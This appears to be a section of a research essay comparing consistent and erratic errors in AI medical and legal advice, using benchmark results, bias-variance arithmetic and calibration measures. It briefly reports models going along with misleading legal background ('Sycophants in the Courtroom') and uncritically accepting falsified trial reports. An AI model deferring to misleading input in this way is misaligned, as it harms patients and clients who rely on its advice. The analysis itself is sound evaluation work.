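Turk tested six models on 224 cancer cases, using the altered records and pre-written expectations described earlier. His Causal Sensitivity Score gives 1 point if the treatment advice changes as it should, half a point if it changes partly or the model only acknowledges the new fact, and 0 if nothing changes. He compared this with a coverage score, which mainly measures how many of an oncologist panel's recommended treatments appear in the model's advice on the unaltered case.

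| Model | Coverage score | Sensitivity score | Edits with a full, correct update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 33.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 35.4% |

Turk emphasises that the two scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Grok comes last on coverage and first on sensitivity, and the rank correlation is −0.49. As he acknowledges, with only six models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.36). The reversal also depends on the half points. If only full updates count, which is closer to responsiveness as defined here, GPT-5 comes first on both measures and the rank correlation becomes +0.26. It is safer to conclude that coverage is a poor guide to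 responsiveness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same coverage score, but Sonnet fully updated its advice on a third of the edits and GPT-5.4 on a fifth.

Responsiveness also varied with the kind of fact. When Turk added a note that an earlier treatment had failed, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.87. When he added or removed a record of surgery, the best score was 0.17. This failure seems serious, because whether a tumour has been removed determines much of what should happen next. The low score may partly reflect flawed edits, though. Medical reviewers found 29 of the 49 surgery edits they checked incoherent, and a model is usually right not to act on an incoherent edit. Turk reports that the failure persists among the coherent edits, but there are few of them.

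He also let the models look up sections of the chart themselves. Five of the six then did better on the surgery edits, with a top score of 0.27. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05 even though it opened the same sections as the others, which suggests that its low score was not caused by failing to find the information.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change a diagnosis when the key symptoms change. It uses 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a patient's account of an illness. The second keeps most of that account but replaces the details that separate the right diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes correct. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96% of those.

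The main measure is how often a model that got the first case right gives the same diagnosis for the second. This happened 52% of the time for GPT-5 and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that changes its diagnosis can still get the second case wrong. The published figures are enough to work out how often each model repeated the first diagnosis, gave the correct new one, or gave neither.

| Model | First case right | New diagnosis found | Old diagnosis kept | Another wrong diagnosis |
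|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |

The last three columns count only pairs in which the model got the first case right. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to this error because they associate diseases more strongly with particular symptoms. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two found the new one equally often, because Claude switched to a third disease more often. Each of the 15 models that worked without extra software found the new diagnosis in between 16% and 30% of these pairs.

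The researchers kept only cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. This makes them harder than a typical clinic's cases, so even the best models got barely half of the unedited ones right. Qwen3-32B did better when it worked inside a system that looked up evidence for and against each candidate disease and drew on solved training cases. Its accuracy on the unedited cases rose from 40% to 69%, and the share of new diagnoses it then found rose from 29% to 35%.

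In both of these tests, the edit should change the answer. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested smaller changes. They altered one value at a time in 1,001 notes about patients admitted to intensive care (changing a heart rate from 89 to 120, for example) and asked eight models to predict whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay. With the full notes, changing a vital sign flipped the predicted outcome about 4% of the time. One abnormal reading shouldn't usually decide whether doctors expect a patient to die, so this low rate isn't a fault in itself.

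The direction of the change is more informative. With the full notes, the predicted risk of death moved the right way after 67% of the edits, compared with about half expected by chance. With short notes that listed only vital signs and demographic details, it moved the right way after 88% of edits, and the predicted outcome flipped after 22%. The models' predictions evidently reflected some of what the readings meant, but the readings had less influence when the note contained a lot of other information. A real patient's record looks more like the full notes. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues' scoring is imperfect because it treats very high and very low readings as equally severe, but this applies to both kinds of note.

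A yes-or-no output can hide a model's response to edits. On the short notes, GPT-OSS-120B correctly predicted whether patients would die 93% of the time, and its prediction changed after 1.6% of the edits. About 7% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would score just as well. The model's estimated risk moved in the right direction 82% of the time, but almost never far enough to change the prediction.

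On these figures, missing a decisive edit looks much more common than flipping on a paraphrase. Turk's models fully updated their advice after about a third of the edits at best, while the newest models on the X-ray leaderboard flip on around a tenth of hard pairs. Part of that gap comes from the tests. One counts pairs, which gives a lower number than counting cases, and the others use near-ties or edits that sometimes contradict the rest of the record. But the gap is still large enough that developers should not assume a model with a low flip rate will change its advice when a decisive fact changes.

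### When models follow evidence too readily

An adviser could score well on every decisive edit by believing whatever it reads. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* with a dataset called MedCounterFact. They started with 203 questions about whether a treatment works better than an alternative, each with reports of the relevant clinical trials. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. For example, a trial of a blood pressure drug might become a trial of heroin or a bowling ball.

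Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. Without the trial reports, they were more likely to say they were uncertain about the altered treatments. With the reports, they answered much as they did for the real drugs. Telling the models to be sceptical raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. With toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses showed no sign in their reasoning that anything was wrong.

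How much of this is a failure depends on what was substituted. It is reasonable for a model to believe a trial report about an unfamiliar drug, because new drugs have unfamiliar names. The questions also asked what "these studies" showed, and a model can summarise a study correctly without recommending the treatment. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know exactly where a model should stop trusting its sources. But a confident summary of the trial results would badly serve a patient who asked whether a toxic dose of cocaine would help.

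Models ignore a decisive symptom in *MedEinst* and accept heroin as a medicine in *MedCounterFact*, two tests that require them to use their own knowledge differently. In *MedEinst*, a model has to weigh a few new details against a familiar picture of a disease, whereas in *MedCounterFact* it has to draw a conclusion from evidence supplied in the prompt. Making models more responsive to new information in general could therefore fix the first problem and worsen the second. A useful adviser would give a new fact more weight when it is both relevant and believable, so a test of responsiveness should include some edits that the adviser ought to question.

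### Legal questions

The evidence is thinner in law. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes, each giving the facts and both sides' arguments and asking which party should win. When given exactly the same question several times with the temperature at 0, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all since replaced, sometimes changed their answer.

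This instability appeared when the same question was repeated, so it doesn't show how the models respond to rewording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, reports that a model can become steadier under repetition while becoming less steady under rewording, or the reverse. The questions were also hard, with serious arguments on both sides. If a model finds a case almost evenly balanced, the tiny numerical differences that remain at temperature 0 could change its answer. That would still be awkward for a client, who sees only a confident answer.

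Paraphrase is harder to test in law because a single word can change a person's rights. *LexFlip* (2026) tests automatic methods for checking that a rewritten legal text keeps its meaning, using edits such as replacing the French *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). The best method checks whether each text implies the other, as Faghih and colleagues did for their paraphrases. But the edits resemble the examples that developers use to train such checkers, so the method may do less well on subtler changes. A study that relied on a weak checker would miss some changes in meaning and wrongly count the sensible changes in legal advice that followed as flips.

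Researchers have also begun to edit the facts of legal cases. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) is the closest match to the two measures used here. It uses 8,000 short Chinese-language accounts of crimes. Some edits should change the statutes that apply or the sentence, and others should change neither. *PROSE* (2026) edits cases so that a guilty defendant becomes innocent. Its instructions for reviewing the edits require the new facts to cover every act that could support the charge. If a man took goods from a shop five times, evidence that he paid on one occasion wouldn't clear him. The instructions also forbid leaving the old fact beside the new one, a flaw that Turk's automatic edits could introduce.

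A third kind of edit keeps the facts and changes the law. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a model decides whether a set of facts violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violate Article 3, which forbids torture. The correct verdict can be the same under both articles, so an unchanged answer isn't always wrong. The clearest test therefore uses only cases where the two verdicts should differ.

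Two more studies test changes that should not affect a model's answer. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) alters details that should have no legal effect, such as a person's gender. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) supplies misleading legal background, which may change the date a rule takes effect or the area it covers. The second study has the same difficulty as MedCounterFact, because lawyers would often want a model to rely on a plausible legal text.

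The legal studies mostly have the model predict or deliver a judgment. A tenant who asks whether an eviction notice is valid needs advice instead, and may not know which facts matter. So neither these studies nor the medical rates give a sound basis for estimating how often a chatbot's advice to such a person would flip or miss a changed fact.

### Which failure grows with capability?

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy with consistency in 34 models. The models answered about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option every time. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51, so the less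 accurate models tended to be more consistent. Among larger models, the correlation was +0.79.

The negative correlation probably arises because six of the small models chose the same option number for nearly every question. Their scores were almost identical on all six benchmarks, and all were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models from different developers wouldn't match so closely otherwise. Answering this way makes them almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance, which lowers the correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence about small models that understand the task, and it doesn't show that small models are generally consistently wrong and large ones reliably right.

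The figure is positive partly because of arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right has few wrong answers to spread across the different wordings. It doesn't show whether the remaining errors are consistent or inconsistent. The models are also old, and none is close to the current leaders.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at the errors. They split a model's error into two parts:

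error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are pure scatter.

Advisers A and B show how this works, if the ten wordings are the source of the scatter and each answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong. On B's unstable cases the average score is 0.8. The bias is 0.2, so bias² is 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Together they make an error of 0.20, of which 80% is variance. For A the figure is 0%, because it gives the same answer every time. (The 89% calculated for B earlier was the share of all the variation in its results, which also includes differences between cases.)

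Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times in most of their tests. Answers varied because of random sampling and, on the multiple-choice tests, because the researchers changed the worked examples before the question, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models handle paraphrases. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

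The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more steps they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of remaining errors that were consistent grew with model size. On the hardest questions, the share due to variance stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. If the pattern carries over to advice, a stronger model would make mostly consistent errors on routine cases and more erratic ones on difficult cases, so a clinic could see both kinds of failure in a single system.

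It is less clear whether longer reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning reduced disagreement between paraphrases in the Qwen3 models. In the tests by Lunardi and colleagues, asking mostly older models to reason step by step lowered their consistency by about 7%. On the X-ray leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 flipped slightly more often with its reasoning mode on (9.5% of pairs) than with it off (8.4%). Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced the share of error from variance in every model except Sonnet 4. Models trained to reason may benefit more than models only prompted to, but the X-ray result suggests that this training doesn't guarantee a benefit, at least for questions that depend on reading an image.

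There is even less sign that responsiveness improves with size. In *MedEinst*, Qwen3 models with 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters found the new diagnosis in 26%, 29% and 28% of the pairs where they had diagnosed the original case correctly. This is weak evidence about whether capability improves responsiveness, because the larger models were no better on the unedited cases either. In MedCounterFact, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters was about as likely to accept absurd treatments as one with 8 billion.

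The mix of errors that users see also depends on how the developer uses the model's answers. Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini at each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Pooling enough answers, as in the voting described earlier, can therefore turn a capable but erratic model into a system whose remaining errors are mostly consistent.

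## Which profile does more harm at the same error rate?

Advisers A and B differ in accuracy as well as stability, so comparing them doesn't show how much harm comes from the pattern of their errors alone. Suppose instead that one system always recommends a drug dose that is 10 mg too high, while another is 10 mg too high half the time and 10 mg too low the other half. The usual statistical measure of total error is the mean squared error (the average of the squared errors), which is 100 for both systems.

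Mean squared error splits into the two parts that Hägele and colleagues used to describe models' mistakes:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each error equals the average error, or bias, b, plus a deviation from it, d, so its square is b² + 2bd + d². When the squares are averaged, the middle term disappears because the deviations average to zero, leaving b² plus the average of d², which is the variance. The first system has a bias of 10 mg and no variance, while the second has no bias and a variance of 100 mg².

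### Does noise deserve as much attention as bias?

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein built their 2021 book *Noise* on this equation. By noise they mean unwanted variation in judgments that ought to agree. *Signal failure* (Prospect, 2021) repeats one of their examples, in which two psychiatrists independently assessed 426 hospital patients and agreed on the diagnosis only half the time. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) quotes the book's conclusion that noise "should have the same high priority" as bias. Kahneman and his colleagues argue that noise is often the larger part of the error, and that overpricing one insurance policy doesn't make up for underpricing another. One can also measure noise without knowing the right answer.

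They add that reducing noise lowers total error as much as reducing bias "by the same amount". This is true if the amounts are measured in squared units. For a system with a bias of 10 mg and a standard deviation of 2 mg, cutting the bias by 1 mg lowers the mean squared error by 19, but cutting the standard deviation by 1 mg lowers it by only 3.

The equation also implies that giving everyone the same wrong answer can reduce the mean squared error. Suppose three patients all need 100 mg, and a system recommends 100, 110 and 120 mg. The mean squared error is 167. If the system recommended the average, 110 mg, to all three, the error would fall to 100, although nobody would get the right dose. Squaring gives larger errors more weight, so halving the 20 mg error outweighs adding a 10 mg error for the first patient. Whether the patients are better off depends on the drug. If harm begins at 15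 mg too much, the change protects the third patient, but if it begins at 5 mg, all three patients are harmed instead of two.

The harm also depends on the direction of the error. *Noise* concedes that overestimates and underestimates are rarely equally bad. Its example is a lift manufacturer, for whom underestimating the maximum load is expensive but overestimating it is catastrophic. Prospect argues that this undermines the case for convergence, because nobody knows in advance which kind of error a group will converge on. If only overdoses do harm, the system that is always 10 mg too high harms every patient, while the erratic one harms half. A third system that is always 10 mg too low would also score 100 but harm nobody.

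A defender of the equation could reply that a clinic should first get the best estimate it can and then subtract a safety margin, which can be smaller if the estimates don't scatter. A known bias is even easier to handle, since the clinic can just subtract 10 mg. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, similarly notes that when a team's shots all miss a target in the same direction, an observer can predict where the next one will land. But a patient alone with a chatbot has seen only one answer, which isn't enough to reveal a consistent bias.

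Two other objections matter less here. The first is that the equation needs a true value, so it doesn't apply to judgments that have none, such as how severe a sentence should be, as the book accepts. An eviction notice is usually either valid or invalid, but there may be no single correct figure for fair compensation. Giving two tenants with identical facts different figures still seems unfair, though the equation can't be used to measure the error. The second objection comes from the blog post *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, which calls the book's topic important but says its recommendations rest on a selective reading of weak studies. That is a reason to doubt the recommendations, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

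The most serious limitation for chatbots is that much high-stakes advice is either right or wrong. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and Its Applications*, showed that bias and variance behave quite differently when answers are scored that way. A system that recommends three different doses can settle on their average, but "go to hospital" and "wait" have no average, so a system that stops varying between them has to settle on one. As with majority voting, settling on one answer helps only on cases that the system usually gets right.

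### Many users with the same question

Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot in a day, and each has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. The expected number of wrong answers is 100, however the errors are related. How far the daily total strays from 100 depends on ρ, the correlation between any two users' errors:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of users and p is the error rate. Np(1 − p) is the variance if the errors are independent, and the bracket accounts for the correlation between each user's error and those of the other N − 1. With ρ = 0, the variance is 90 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so nearly every day has between 80 and 120 errors. With ρ = 0.05, the bracket is about 51 and the standard deviation rises to about 68.

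With a correlation of 0.05, if one user gets a wrong answer, the chance that another user does too rises from 10% to 14.5%. Even this small correlation makes a day with 170 wrong answers unremarkable, although such a day would practically never happen if errors were independent.

Stable errors cause this kind of clustering only when people bring the same case. If all 1,000 users have unrelated problems, an adviser that never varies will fail them more or less independently. But a drug recall or a change in eviction law can prompt thousands of people to ask the same question in the same week. If all 1,000 users ask about one case and the adviser always gives the same answer, ρ is 1, and there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone gets the wrong answer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) makes a related point about screening job and loan applicants: a shared algorithm that is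 more accurate case by case can still fail everyone at once when conditions become unfavorable.

Errors that come all at once are worse than the same number spread out only if harm grows faster than the number of errors. If each wrong answer does the same damage, 100 errors every day are as bad as 1,000 every tenth day. But an emergency department that can handle 100 needless visits in a day may not be able to handle 1,000, and the people who needed a bed that day would also suffer.

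*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for small open models. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.70. Dividing N by the bracket in the formula gives the number of independent forecasters that a group is equivalent to, which was about 1.4 for the ten copies.

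Randomness made the errors less likely to coincide. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. So some inconsistency can keep a population from failing all at once with little loss of accuracy, at least in this test. The variation came from random sampling rather than rewording, and the questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may make models err together more than usual.

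### Asking more than once

People also ask the same question more than once. Suppose an erratic adviser gives a wrong answer to 20% of the wordings of any question, and a user chooses each new wording independently of the last. A second adviser also has a 20% error rate, but it is always wrong on a fifth of cases and always right on the rest.

| Chance for a randomly chosen case | Erratic adviser | Adviser with stable errors |
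|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong answer in ten consultations | 89% | 20% |
| At least one right answer in three consultations | 99.2% | 80% |

If both advisers are wrong 20% of the time and the erratic one's errors are independent, erratic advice is worse where a single error is enough to do harm. When a man checks before each dose whether he can take a painkiller with his blood thinner, and the right answer is no, ten checks have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one mistaken yes. Stable error is worse where a single correct warning is enough to keep someone safe. If a woman with chest pain asks three times and would go to hospital after any warning, the erratic adviser has a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of warning her at least once, but the stable one fails her every time if hers is one of the cases it gets wrong.

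The 99.2% depends on how she responds to conflicting answers. If she follows the majority of the three, she is right 89.6% of the time. If she wants to avoid the hospital and stops asking as soon as she hears that she can wait, she has a 49% chance of getting that answer within three attempts. With the stable adviser, the chance stays at 20% however often she asks. So an erratic adviser can do more harm to people who look for the answer they want.

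### When every system fails the same person

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each ask two chatbots a question, and each chatbot is wrong 10% of the time. If both run on the same model and all its errors are stable, 100 people get two wrong answers. If the errors are independent, only 10 people do, and another 180 get one right answer and one wrong. There are 200 wrong answers either way, but 90 more people get at least one right answer when the errors are independent.

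Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raised this problem for hiring and lending in 2022. They argue that an employer that rejects a qualified applicant for an arbitrary reason doesn't necessarily wrong her, because it has no general duty to applicants to choose in the way that best serves its own aims. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, they all reject her for the same arbitrary reason. Creel and Hellman think exclusion on that scale needs a justification, even when the algorithm is accurate overall. They propose that employers choose at random, for each decision, among several models of about equal accuracy, so that the errors fall on different people at different times.

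In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues define *outcome homogenisation* as the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They found that sharing training data reliably increased it, generally more for individuals than for groups. A check that compares only group averages could therefore miss people whom every system fails. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks, and depended on the method of adaptation.

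Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of jobs limits how many people can get one. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will not get a job, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing an algorithm only changes who those ten are. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the result would be different if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, since more algorithms would then mean more jobs, but they consider that unrealistic.

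Advice is more like the threshold case. Correctly telling one patient that she needs a hospital doesn't prevent anyone else from getting correct advice, so using different chatbots can leave fewer people without a right answer. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness requires giving every candidate some chance of a job, partly because some candidates have a stronger claim than others. That reason is weaker for patients, since two people with the same illness have an equal claim to correct advice. If a system can't be right for everyone, there is at least some argument for not giving the same people wrong advice every time.

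Using models from different companies may do little to vary the errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped.

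They also simulated 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms chose purely at random. When each firm used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

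*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But an event that surprises everyone will make all forecasts wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation is to be expected. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, because some questions are hard for every model. The reason for the shared errors matters when deciding whether developers are at fault, but whatever the reason, a patient who consults a second chatbot is likely to get the same mistake again.

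### Errors that depend on how a person writes

All the calculations for the erratic adviser assumed that the wording varies at random from one consultation to the next. But people have writing habits, so someone who writes hesitantly, or makes spelling mistakes in a second language, will probably still do so on the third attempt.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether such habits affect medical advice. They used 61 synthetic cancer cases with patients' questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases where the patient's sex was medically relevant. They altered each message in nine ways. Two of the changes swapped or removed the patient's gender, and two made the tone uncertain or "colourful" (more dramatic). The other five added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text in all lower or upper case.

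GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version. A smaller program then classified each reply by whether it told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource. To allow for random sampling, the researchers ran the original messages again and subtracted that background rate. These are some of the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points above the background:

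| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only the cases with clinicians' answers. The study's averages over all nine changes are 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* says that the models became 7–9% more likely to recommend managing at home, but that figure counts changes in both directions, and the shift towards staying at home was closer to 5 points.

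Overall accuracy on these messages did not change. The models wrongly advised sick people to stay at home more often, but other answers must have improved enough to offset these errors. A hospital that compared only error rates would see no difference between the original and altered messages, even though the altered ones exposed patients to more danger.

With extra spaces in the messages, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Across most of the changes, the models were more likely to wrongly tell women than men that they didn't need to see a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed.

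In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, seven of the changes lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average. Accuracy fell about as much when the model received the whole case at once (7.5 points) as in a conversation of several turns (7.6 points), although Gourabathina and colleagues say that conversation amplifies the problem.

Some of these changes may not be true paraphrases. A dramatic or hesitant account can suggest different symptoms, so a model that responds to it may not be responding to style alone. Extra spaces and lower-case letters don't have this problem. A small Llama model rewrote the messages for tone and gender and also classified all the replies, so its mistakes could affect the results, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The models tested are also several generations old. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that the study shows brittle behaviour but doesn't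 establish that any particular change will reliably push advice in one direction.

Doctors may be less easily swayed by style than AI models are. Medical Economics reports follow-up work in which changes of style or tone did not affect clinicians' judgment. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares models and clinicians directly, found that models were more sensitive to changes of gender and style, while clinicians were more sensitive to changes of format, such as an AI-written summary of the case.

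Adviser B, which fails under two of the ten wordings on half of its case types, shows how much patients' writing habits could matter. Suppose each wording represents how a tenth of patients write. If the two failing wordings differ from one case type to the next, everyone gets about 90% accuracy. If they are always the same two, perhaps the hesitant one and the misspelt one, then 80% of patients get perfect advice and the other 20% get the right answer only half the time. B's accuracy is 90% and its flip rate is 50% in both situations. For that 20% of patients, B makes 50 stable errors, which they will never discover by asking again in their usual style.

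Adviser A gives the same answer whatever the writing style, so its accuracy is 84% for every style. It could still be unfair. If its 16 stable errors were all on conditions that mainly affect women, or on rare diseases, patients with those conditions would bear all the harm.

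## Which errors can confidence scores and audits detect?

A stable error keeps doing harm until somebody notices it. To catch errors, a clinic might rely on the AI adviser's own confidence scores, or run an audit in which staff give the adviser test cases and check its answers for faults. Whether either method works depends largely on whether the errors vary with the wording of the question and whether anyone knows the right answers.

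### Calibrated but uninformative

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the supposed probability that an answer is right. A system has good calibration if answers with a score of 0.8 turn out to be right about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. The Brier score grades these numbers by comparing each confidence score p with the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

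Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the standard way of splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

These are calculated by grouping answers by confidence score and finding each group's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's score and its accuracy, so despite the name, a perfectly calibrated system has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the system's overall accuracy. It is zero if every answer has the same score, and large if high-scoring answers are right far more often than low-scoring ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, and does not depend on the confidence scores.

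Suppose the clinic can score answers from Advisers A and B in two ways. It can give every answer a fixed score equal to the adviser's overall accuracy, or it can score each answer by agreement, the share of the ten wordings that got the same answer.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed score of 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| A, agreement | 0.026 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
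| B, fixed score of 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| B, agreement | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.020 |

With the fixed scores, both advisers are perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use the scores to decide which answers to check. Agreement scores completely separate B's right answers, which score 1 or 0.8, from its wrong answers, which all score 0.2. B's calibration gets slightly worse, because the answers that score 0.8 are always right. For A, agreement scores do harm, because all 160 of its wrong answers score 1. As with voting, the good result for B depends on B usually being right where its answers vary.

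Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, is usually measured with the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results and found values of about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated system that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the system also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them.

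Some recent systems do better on medical exam questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models that give a probability for each option and found AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.90. But a confidence score is hard to interpret without testing the particular model. Two of the models, JEV and Solar Decide, each gave many answers a probability of at least 90%. Those probabilities averaged about 98% for both models, but JEV was right on 98.3% of the answers and Solar Decide on 89.2%. A doctor who trusted Solar Decide's scores would expect one error in 50 of these answers, when the actual rate was about one in nine.

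A method can also be good at ranking answers by how likely they are to be right but bad at estimating that likelihood. In tests on clinical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that the method with the best discrimination was among the worst calibrated for several models. Confidence scores can also change with the wording of the request for them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and reworded only that request. This moved the scores of between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, so an adviser whose answers never change could still give inconsistent warnings.

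### Turning disagreement into a warning

Instead of asking a model how confident it is, a developer can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. The best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question, with enough randomness for the model's less likely answers to appear. A second program then grouped the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If P(c) is the probability of group c, then

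semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the ten answers that fall in group c. If the patient with the headache sends her message ten times and gets "wait" seven times and "hospital" three times, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two answers. Ten identical answers give zero, whether waiting is safe or fatal, because the formula doesn't account for whether the answers are correct.

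Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with about 0.69 for the standard entropy of the text and 0.70 for asking the model to judge its own answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a different one. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

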